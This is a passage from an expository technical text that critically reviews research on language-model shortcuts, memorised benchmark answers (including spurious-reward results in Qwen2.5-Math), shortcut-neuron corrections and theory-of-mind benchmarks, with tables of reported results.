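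Switching off the heads worked better, reducing the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6 and changing accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point. The heads therefore carry most of the cue and little that the model needs to judge other reviews. Most of the remaining drop came from the Good actor, whose name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points, while the Bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than one point. The main patching experiments used only the Bad actor, so they may have missed components that respond to the Good one.

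### Testing a model by training it further

Planted cues can show whether a method detects a known shortcut. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used simulated planets to study whether a model that predicts well has learned the laws behind its data. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, but he couldn't explain why it moved that way. Newton's law of gravitation explains the orbits and also applies to other problems.

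Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. To find out whether it had learned Newton's law, they trained it further on a few examples of a new task and looked at how it generalised. They call this an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read the model's activations.

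The general method starts with a state, which is whatever determines what can happen next. For a planet, that includes its mass, position and velocity. In a simpler experiment, the state is a position on a line of five squares, starting at square 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the model on 100 labelled sequences and record its predictions for others. They repeat this with 100 different labellings and calculate two scores:

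R-IB = probability of the same prediction for two sequences with the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two sequences with different states

A model that always predicts 0 would do perfectly on the first and very badly on the second. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-square line, the transformer's top predictions were all legal moves, but it scored only 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second. On Othello, where the state is the board, 99.9% of its top predictions were legal, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

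The model also did poorly after further training on the planets. The researchers gave it some examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the rest. A program then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's formula is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When a simple method received the true state, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

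That comparison isn't quite fair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model couldn't work out the mass, and therefore the force, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also tried systems with two bodies of similar mass, whose motion should reveal both masses, and the formula was still wrong. In a small test, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did poorly as well, but the prompt never mentioned that the numbers were forces, so these models may still know Newton's law.

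The researchers suspect that the models learn only as much about the state as their original task requires. When they trained a model to reconstruct Othello boards, it often produced an incorrect board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. The probe's predictions for different boards were also more similar when those boards allowed the same moves.

The Othello results also raise doubts about the probe. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one. Yet when both learned to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained model reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. Othello training had therefore taught the model something useful about the board that the probe didn't pick up.

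Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores do better on three new Othello tasks of this kind. They combine the scores into one ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, omitting the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores for all ten models gives the same sizes to within about 0.01, and all three are negative, meaning that models with a higher ratio did worse. One untrained model has an extreme ratio of about 23, but the correlations stay negative without it.

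### Kepler's route to the right answer

The planet model may also have failed for a more specific reason: it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the model that Vafa and colleagues had released. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training it had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe on its token vectors could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86.

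Liu and colleagues trained their own models on ordinary coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up. When the models were given 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When they were given only two, R² was 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the shape. The first kind of model, which the researchers call Keplerian, made better predictions than the second, which they call Newtonian.

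A single planet orbiting a single sun follows an ellipse, so fitting an ellipse is a good way to predict its path. It is a shortcut only if someone takes the score as evidence that the model understands gravity. Liu and colleagues identified the two routes with probes but didn't test them by changing the activations. Their planets also all orbit under the same gravitational strength, which makes the forces easier to work out.

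Another weakness of tests that use further training is that the result may depend on how that training changes the model. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a model on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities. The model never saw the cities' coordinates, but its activations formed a recognisable world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by training the model further on one task at a time, with a small set of examples from the other tasks. The model could use the new cities in all the tasks to a significant degree after training on angles, but only for distances after training on distances.

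The model had the same map in both cases. If a researcher had tested it only with distances, the model would have seemed to have learned separate tricks for separate tasks. The planet model could likewise contain more structure than its force predictions suggest, although Liu and colleagues' examination of its coordinates gives independent reason to think its map of space was poor.

There is some evidence that better internal representations do help with later training. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), models learned to solve Rubik's cubes. Those first trained explicitly on how the cube works had states that were easier to read with probes, and they gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on hard cubes. When only the amount of initial training varied, probe accuracy strongly predicted the gain. A poor result after further training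 is therefore a reason to suspect a poor representation, but it can have other causes, as Park's cities show.

### From planted cues to ordinary ones

A controlled experiment gives an error rate that researchers can't get from an ordinary model. If a method passes the wrong model 59% of the time when the answer is known, a pass on a commercial model means little. Success in a controlled experiment is weaker evidence that a method will work on ordinary models. Eshuijs and colleagues found the heads that read actors' names in GPT-2, but they knew which name to look for and could replace it with a neutral one. In an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows all the cues, and they may be spread over many words. For instance, the blind scores on the Ukrainian law exam seem to come partly from the phrasing of whole answer options. Larger models may also process even a simple cue differently.

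Eshuijs and colleagues tried to find cues without knowing them in advance. Their method picks out heads that strongly favour one label, then calculates how much each word in the review contributes through them. On reviews with no planted names, it detected ratings such as "4/10", a known cue in this dataset, better than two standard methods. It also flagged words like "good", which are legitimate evidence of what the reviewer thought. The calculation treats an actor's name, a rating and a word of praise the same way, so someone still has to decide which the model should be allowed to use.

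## Finding and suppressing memorised answers

Remembered answers shouldn't count towards a maths benchmark score, because they are not evidence of mathematical skill. It is hard to tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out, and a strange result from 2025 gave researchers a reason to investigate.

### Better scores from random rewards

Developers often train maths models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes solutions that reach the right answer more likely. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers.

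In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment. In one version, every solution had a 50% chance of a reward. In another, they rewarded solutions that matched a wrong answer the model often gave. Both versions raised Qwen's score noticeably, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse. Qwen may have memorised much of the benchmark, so that the training brought the answers out, or it may have been so good at maths that almost any training helped.

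The researchers looked for memorised questions by giving each model the first part of a problem and letting it continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, completed it with the original wording, "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

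The table shows the models' results when they saw the first 60% of each problem. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench are newer than Qwen2.5, and the other four benchmarks are older.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question exactly | Llama 3.1 8B completes it exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% |
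| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The first column is very hard to explain without contamination, because a model that had not seen the problems would not guess the exact wording of the last 40% more than half the time. The correct answers are weaker evidence, because the missing part may not matter or the answer may be easy to guess. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 15.0% of MATH-500 right from the same fragments.

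The test shows that Qwen has stored many of the questions, and probably their solutions. As with the missing images, the test doesn't show what Qwen does when it has the whole question.

The official chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn, also explains part of the puzzle. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. Training with almost any reward could teach the model to cope with the template. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen back to about its score without the template. They interpret this as a sign of recall, but a model that could already solve the problems would recover in the same way.

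### Rewards on problems nobody has seen

To separate memory from ability, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which no model can have memorised. They trained Qwen on 700 problems with five steps, and separately on 700 with ten. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave small, unstable gains at best, and these faded on the longer problems. Performance collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards so that better answers received lower ones.

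This fits the contamination account, but the two experiments differ in more than contamination. The answers to the new problems are long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of marking them right or wrong. Skill at competition maths also may not help much with this kind of calculation. Freshly written competition problems would have made a closer comparison.

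Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a limit in the training method, which discourages any update that takes a token's probability below 0.8 or above 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so the method discourages large random changes in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The method therefore discourages only large decreases, and on average the token becomes more likely.

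Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already favours. On MATH-500, Qwen gave high probabilities to the digits of its answers before the training, as one would expect if it had memorised them. But random rewards would also strengthen an answer the model had calculated with confidence.

### Locating the change in Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find the memorised answers inside the model. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on wrong rewards. They call a question leaked if the original got it wrong and the trained version got it right, and stable if both got it right.

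The "leaked" label assumes part of what the study sets out to show, because a model can get a question right for the first time by luck or because it has learned the answer format. Some questions on LiveMathBench also went from wrong to right, and Yan and colleagues attribute that to format and existing ability, since they treat that benchmark as free of leaks.

They began with perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text:

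perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the tokens)

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, and if it is certain of every token, its perplexity is 1. During training, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while that of the full text rose. The researchers call this divergence the "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as a sign that the model is losing general language ability in favour of memorised answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, another open model, both perplexities rose.

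When a model gets more answers right, its perplexity on the correct answers usually falls, however it reaches them. The fall in answer perplexity, which is one half of the paradox, therefore adds little evidence beyond the rise in accuracy. Answer perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, but the trained model gets only 21% of that benchmark right.

The researchers next used activation patching, which was possible because the two versions of Qwen have the same architecture. They ran both versions on the same question, copied one layer's activations from the trained version into the original, and measured how much of the trained version's accuracy this restored. Copying MLP activations restored much more than copying attention heads. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

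Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal. Patching alone doesn't single out those three layers, because patching earlier ones worked about as well. But a probe best distinguished leaked from stable questions at layer 20, and a mathematical model of how activations change from layer to layer showed the two groups separating fastest at layers 18 to 20. Neither result shows why the groups separate, which could be due to memory or to leaked questions being harder.

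The researchers also applied the logit lens to a question they consider an obvious leak, which asks for a + b, where a and b are the limits of x in −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. In a successful run, the right answer, 4, appeared faintly at layer 19 and strongly at layer 23. In a failed run, where the model answered 3, some later MLP layers still pushed towards 4. This could be the effect of a stored answer, but the failed working also contains a 4 as an intermediate limit. In the successful run, the model had written out every step, ending with −1 + 5, so it needed no memory to finish the sum.

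### Putting the old weights back

Restoring the original weights in part of the trained model is a stronger test. If the training took effect in certain layers, restoring those layers should remove the new answers. The table shows accuracy on the leaked questions after Yan and colleagues restored the original MLP weights in different layers.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
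| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 18–20 keep the training | not given | 42% |
| Only layers 21–22 keep the training | 80% | 32% |
| Only layers 18–22 keep the training | not given | 46% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that Qwen had gained on the MATH-500 questions, and 16 of the 38 it had gained on MinervaMath, so these layers contribute to the gains. Accuracy on the stable questions hardly changed, which means general damage to the model can't fully explain the drop.

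The case for a special trigger is weaker. The first reset covers three layers and the second covers two. Per layer, the losses are similar, at 4 and 3 points on MATH-500 and about 5 points each on MinervaMath. For this model, the researchers don't report resetting three layers elsewhere, which would show whether layers 18 to 20 stand out. All the percentages are even, as they would be with 50 questions per benchmark. If so, the drop from 98% to 86% is six questions.

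Mixing old and new layers also does some harm of its own. On MinervaMath, all three versions that kept the training in only a few layers did worse than the original model. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign that the layers work together. So some of the loss from a reset may come from a mismatch between layers.

### How the original model could score 78%

By definition, the original model got every leaked question wrong, so it should have scored zero on them, not 78%. Yan and colleagues attribute this score to contamination from before the training, but that doesn't explain why the same model failed these questions when they were chosen.

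The most likely explanation is that the researchers chose the questions under one set of conditions and tested the resets under another. Their results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, also suggest this. Its trained version got only 39.5% of its 38 leaked questions right, although it should have got them all right.

The chat template is a plausible explanation. Wu and colleagues report that the original Qwen got 253 MATH-500 questions right with the template and 361 without it. Removing the template therefore turned at least 108 wrong answers into right ones, without any training. A later experiment by Yan and colleagues uses 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, so format could account for most of them. Chance could also contribute, because a model that samples its answers may get a question wrong once and right the next time.

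The original model could already answer most of the leaked questions. They also seem to be borderline cases, which it gets right under some conditions and wrong under others. A small disturbance is more likely to change a borderline answer than the answer to a stable question, which both versions get right. A reset might therefore lower accuracy more on leaked questions than on stable ones even if Qwen had memorised neither.

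### Comparisons with clean benchmarks and other models

On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the questions that had gone from wrong to right stayed at 70% whichever layers Yan and colleagues restored. They regard this as direct evidence that layers 18 to 20 hold leaked answers rather than general reasoning. But restoring layers changed accuracy more on the stable LiveMathBench questions, the reverse of the pattern on MATH-500. They attribute the reversal to other differences between the two groups of questions. If so, such differences may also have produced the pattern on MATH-500.

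MinervaMath raises a similar doubt. Resets have much the same effect there as on MATH-500, and Yan and colleagues count both benchmarks as contaminated. They report that Qwen became better at completing the leaked MinervaMath questions after the training. But Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen, given the first 60% of each question, could complete only one of the 272. If MinervaMath is mostly clean, a drop after the reset is not a reliable sign of memorised answers.

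The control models, Llama and OLMo, showed none of the internal patterns, so the patterns don't appear in every model that goes through this training. But neither model improved much from the training, so there was hardly any gain for patching to restore. A model that improved without contamination would be a better control. Qwen3-8B did improve and can complete many MATH-500 questions, but it lacked the patching peak in the middle layers, and its largest weight changes were at layer 33 instead of 21 or 22.

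### Nineteen answers out of 128

Yan and colleagues also tried to control the stored answers directly. At each layer, they picked ten neurons and scaled their activations up or down while the model wrote its solution. At layer 18, amplifying them raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points and suppressing them lowered it by 3.8. On the clean benchmark, accuracy changed in no clear pattern.

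This is hard to interpret because the selection method gave higher scores to neurons that promoted the tokens of the correct answer. In one example, the model had to find an infinite sum whose value is 2, and amplification made it answer 2. Its own invented calculations had already reached 2.519, so the answer clearly didn't come from the working. But amplifying neurons chosen partly because they promote "2" might produce that answer even if the model had no memory of the question.

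The last experiment is an audit meant for practical use. It has three steps:

1. A probe at layer 19 scores each question for signs of leakage.
2. If the score is higher than for 99% of a set of control questions, the audit halves the activations of 50 neurons at that layer.
3. A right answer that disappears counts as dependent on the shortcut.

The researchers ran the method on 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right. The probe flagged 79 of them. Suppression made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again, and the other 109 stayed right.

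The audit did not apply suppression to 49 of the 109 questions, so we can't infer anything from their survival. The other 60 survived suppression. Some of those answers may come from real calculation, but halving 50 neurons may also be too weak to block a stored answer, or other components may have compensated. We therefore can't determine from the audit what share of the gain came from memory.

The 19 lost answers show only that suppressing these neurons can make correct answers wrong. Yan and colleagues report no comparison with suppressing 50 random neurons, which might also have changed some borderline answers. They give a p-value of about 0.000004, but all 128 answers were right at the start, so accuracy could only fall. Any disturbance that made 19 of them wrong would have produced the same p-value.

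On AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, the scores didn't change, because the probe flagged no questions and the model ran as usual. This usefully shows that the probe rarely fires on newer benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the suppression is harmless to reasoning, or that the probe detects memorisation and not just the style of MATH-500. Running the probe on the stable MATH-500 questions would help settle the second point.

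### Neurons from a deliberate leak

Nobody outside Alibaba knows what data Qwen was trained on. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, avoided this problem by deliberately leaking a test into training data. They knew the right diagnosis in advance, as did the researchers who trained the database-query models.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on half of the GSM8K test questions, mixed with ordinary instructions. They trained some versions on the questions once and others five times, and used paraphrases for some. For comparison, they trained uncontaminated versions on other data.

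To find the neurons responsible, they first measured how much each neuron's activation differed between a contaminated and an uncontaminated model on the same questions. Then they copied the base model's activations into both models, 512 neighbouring neurons at a time, and calculated a causal score:

causal score = fall in the contaminated model's accuracy + 1 − fall in the uncontaminated model's accuracy

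If patching a group of neurons lowers the contaminated model from 80% to 50% and the uncontaminated one from 20% to 19%, the group's score is 0.30 + 1 − 0.01, or 1.29. A high score means the neurons matter for the inflated result and little else. Patching about 5,000 neurons, 1.4% of those in Llama 2 7B, was enough to lower the contaminated model to roughly the level of the uncontaminated one.

To correct a model's score, the researchers copy the base model's values into these neurons at every token the model writes while answering the benchmark. The table shows some results for Llama 2 on the leaked half of GSM8K. The last column is each model's accuracy on a newer set of maths problems that the researchers consider clean.

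| Extra training | Original score | Corrected score | Score on clean problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 23.7% |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| MATH, another benchmark | 19.5% | 19.0% | 20.6% |

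The correction removes most of the score inflation, including nearly 50 points in the worst case. This is much better evidence than the audit of Qwen, because the researchers knew which models had memorised answers and had another test for comparison.

The patch's effect on uncontaminated models is harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues put the average change at 3%, but that figure holds only if one leaves out the models trained on GSM8K's training questions or lets gains and losses cancel out. Those models saw no test questions and still lost 6.5 points (Llama) and 4.3 points (Mistral). The researchers attribute the lost points to a shortcut too, since the models had got used to the benchmark's format, but some of those points may have reflected real skill. On MAWPS, another set of word problems, the same patch changed the scores of different Llama models by up to 5.4 points in either direction,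 though it barely affected their general knowledge.

Across both families, the corrected scores rank the models almost exactly as the clean problems do, with a correlation of 0.97. Without the correction, the correlation is about 0.79, recalculated from the published scores. Much of the agreement comes from every Mistral model beating every Llama model. The correction raises the correlation among the Mistral models from 0.75 to 0.93, but lowers it among the Llama models from 0.88 to 0.80.

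The neurons probably don't store particular answers, because patching the set found with GSM8K also lowered the score of a model trained on leaked MAWPS questions, from 83.2% to 38.5%. They may support recall more generally. The patch may also undo much of any fine-tuning, since it copies in values from the model before fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the base model is clean, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. If the base model learned the test in its original training, copying its activations would preserve the memorised answers, which would be a serious problem for Qwen.

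### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general sign that doesn't depend on a particular leak. They collected questions that need reasoning, such as GSM8K problems, and questions that need memory, such as trivia about facts. GPT-4o sorted the questions of a mixed benchmark, MMLU-Pro, into the two groups. For each of four open models, they then took the residual stream at the last token of the question and calculated:

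direction = average over reasoning questions − average over memory questions

In the middle layers, this direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and in both English and Chinese. The researchers could also steer a model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations. Steering towards reasoning raised GSM8K scores by 0.8 to 4.1 points, and steering towards memory raised scores on PopQA, a trivia benchmark, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The researchers had tuned the multiple on separate questions.

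Hong and colleagues tested for contamination by pushing models away from reasoning on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. This lowered scores more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push raised GSM8K scores a little. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K and were partly answering from memory.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the "memory" end of the direction comes from questions like "What is the capital city of the USA?". Recalling a capital is the skill a trivia test should measure, and it isn't obvious that a model does this in the same way as it recalls the answer to a maths problem instead of solving it. GSM-Symbolic may also be harder for these models, which would make their performance on it easier to disturb.

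The two kinds of question also use different words. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B on 400 questions of matched length. It sorted 99.75% of them correctly, while a simple classifier using only the words sorted 96% correctly. The direction may therefore reflect little more than the distinctive wording of maths problems. It works in two languages, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it could still reflect a general difference in topic.

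Nabi then compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The two kinds of question were still just as easy to separate, but along a different direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Anyone using such a direction to check a newly trained model would have to extract it again.

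### Which models can researchers test?

| Method | Open weights | Earlier version of the model | Other questions or benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing partial questions | Not needed | Not needed | A newer benchmark for comparison |
| Patching and restoring layers | Needed | Needed | A clean benchmark as a control |
| Shortcut neurons | Needed | Needed, and it must be clean | A clean benchmark to check the correction |
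| Recall–reasoning direction | Needed | Not needed | Reasoning and recall questions, and a changed version of the benchmark |

Researchers also have to locate shortcut neurons separately for each architecture, using models they have deliberately contaminated. Outsiders cannot run any of the internal tests on a closed commercial model. They can compare its scores on the original and changed versions of questions, as researchers have done with olympiad problems, or ask it to complete partial questions.

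However, a chat model may fail to complete a question it has seen. Wu and colleagues gave two versions of Qwen3-8B 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The base version completed 32.0% of the problems exactly, but the chat version, which developers make by training the base version further, completed only 5.8%. The further training had hidden most of the evidence of memorisation, so a low completion rate in a commercial chat model doesn't show that the benchmark was absent from its training data.

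## False-belief tests: several kinds of evidence on one skill

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Researchers have studied it in language models by changing the questions, training new models and patching activations. Some results suggest that models track beliefs, while others suggest that the benchmark scores come from something else.

The classic test is a story about a false belief. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Someone who answers "the box" has given the marble's real location instead of where Sally thinks it is. Psychologists introduced such stories in the 1980s to test children. Harder versions nest one belief inside another, as in "Where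 does Anne think Sally will look?"

### The transparent bag

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two early studies of language models. In one, Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 false-belief tasks. An assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote the tasks specifically for the study, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

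In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that such results could be fragile. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect it to contain chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed this task. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate.

GPT-3.5 may have matched the story to a familiar type and given the usual answer. Or it may have failed to connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, which would be a mistake about the bag rather than about what the person believes. GPT-3.5 is also very old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even frontier models, which match people on many theory-of-mind tests, still fail after simple changes to the tests.

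### Letting a program keep track

Newer benchmarks use longer stories, and models do much worse on them. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, asked why. A model might misread the events, lose track of them as they build up, or follow them correctly and still misjudge what a character believes. To separate these possibilities, the researchers gave part of the work to a conventional program:

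1. The model translates the opening of the story into facts, such as "Mary is in the bathroom".
2. It translates the rest into actions from a fixed list of seven: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell.
3. The program carries out the actions in order, skips any that are impossible and records the situation after each one.
4. The model reads this record and answers the question.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA describes one person's actions in a house, MuMa-ToM describes several people who act and talk, and FanToM consists of conversations that some participants miss part of.

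| What GPT-4o works from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Its own list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| The program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| (Humans) | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The FanToM figures may not be fully comparable, because the paper also gives 78.5% for the program's record, apparently averaged over different question types. But on all three benchmarks, most of the gain came from turning the story into a list of actions, which GPT-4o did itself.

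Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly penalise poor parsing and state tracking, not poor reasoning about beliefs. Their conclusion concerns wrong answers, so it doesn't imply that models reached right answers without reasoning about beliefs. If anything, it suggests that low scores understate how well models do this reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K, where models could often set up a problem but not calculate the answer.

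The program also does some of the belief tracking, because its record includes which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. In the Sally–Anne story, knowing that Sally didn't see the move solves most of the problem. FanToM includes questions about who has access to a piece of information, and a list of who heard what nearly answers them.

Results by question type further complicate the conclusion, because the low overall scores on MMToM-QA came mostly from questions about people's goals. GPT-4o already answered 85.3% of the belief questions correctly from the story alone, and the program raised this only to 91.0%. On goal questions, the program raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.5% to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 37.5 points on goals and nothing on beliefs. On MuMa-ToM, however, GPT-4o's belief score rose from 57.8% to 88.7%.

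The researchers also read 40 of the remaining wrong answers on these two benchmarks. They attributed 13 to a faulty record and 27 to bad reasoning from a correct one. In one story, Karen sees some chips in the microwave and leaves them there, and the model concludes that she was looking for chips.

### Right answers with less reasoning

Lu, Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative routes by training five small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions from two sets of computer-generated stories, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM (*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, 2025). The Hi-ToM training questions had up to three levels of belief. The researchers kept 600 four-level questions for testing, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

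One version of each model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and the required format, but not good reasoning. Another was trained on the correct answers alone. The table shows accuracy on the four-level questions and on the original Hi-ToM benchmark, which mixes questions with zero to four levels. "7B long" is a version of the 7B model that handles longer texts.

| Model | Four levels: before | Reinforcement | Answers only | Mixed: before | Reinforcement | Answers only |
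|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| 1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| 7B long | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 40.7% | 84.5% | 86.5% |

GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the four-level questions, far below a trained model with half a billion parameters.

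As the smaller models improved, they wrote less. Reinforcement learning shortened the 1.5B model's responses by 88.4%, and the two smallest models often just repeated the answer. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and include the 3B model in that description. But GPT-4.1 rated the 3B model's reasoning higher after training (0.60 out of 1, up from 0.42), even though it was shorter. The 7B models still wrote long responses, and their reasoning was useful to another model. GPT-4o-mini's score on the four-level questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when it could read the long-context model's reasoning without the conclusion.

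Shorter responses are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model can track beliefs without writing anything down. The scores are stronger evidence. Before training, every model did worse on the four-level questions than on the mixed ones, as expected, but after training, nine of the ten trained versions did better on the four-level questions than on the mixed ones.

The structure of the stories may explain this. Hi-ToM characters leave a room one at a time, and those still inside know that anyone who has left sees nothing more. If the four people in a question were together, the answer is usually where the object was when the first of them left. This rule doesn't depend on the order of the names, and it gives the right answer to the tangerine question. The stories have only five characters, so the first of any four to leave must be the first or second to leave overall. Adding levels therefore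 leaves fewer possible answers. No experiment has shown that the models use this rule, and the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

Trained models' accuracy also fell by 15 to 21 points when the researchers had ExploreToM stories rewritten as fuller, more natural prose, compared with five points for GPT-4o. The trained models seem to have used the original format as a shortcut, although the rewriting may have made some details less clear. They still scored 70–78%, far above where most of them had started, so they had probably learned more than the format.

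### How much can text statistics explain?

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared 41 open models with 613 people on short passages much like the Sally–Anne story. John puts a book in one place, and someone else moves it, either in front of him or while he is away. The last sentence stops before the location, as in "John thinks the book is in the". For each model, the researchers calculated:

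log odds = log probability of the first location − log probability of the second location

The log odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. Each of the 12 scenarios had 16 versions, which also varied which location the passage mentioned last, so a model couldn't succeed by simply repeating that location.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended significantly on whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

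The researchers then used each model's log odds to predict people's answers. Knowing whether John had seen the move improved the prediction considerably for all 41 models, which wouldn't happen if the statistics of language fully explained people's answers.

A smaller effect was about the same size in people and models. Both chose the first location more often after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" when someone is wrong. On a benchmark made up only of false beliefs, this habit would raise a model's score even if the model didn't track what John saw. It doesn't raise the overall score here because John sees the move in half of the passages.

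The study can't separate such habits from real belief tracking, because its measure of the statistics of language includes everything a model has learned from text, including any ability to track who saw what.

### Looking up what Carla believes

The first internal evidence came from probes. In 2024, as *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two 7B models and used them to read the character's belief and the true state of the world separately. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model retrieves a belief. They mainly studied Llama 3 70B, using stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

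On their account, the model finds the answer in four steps:

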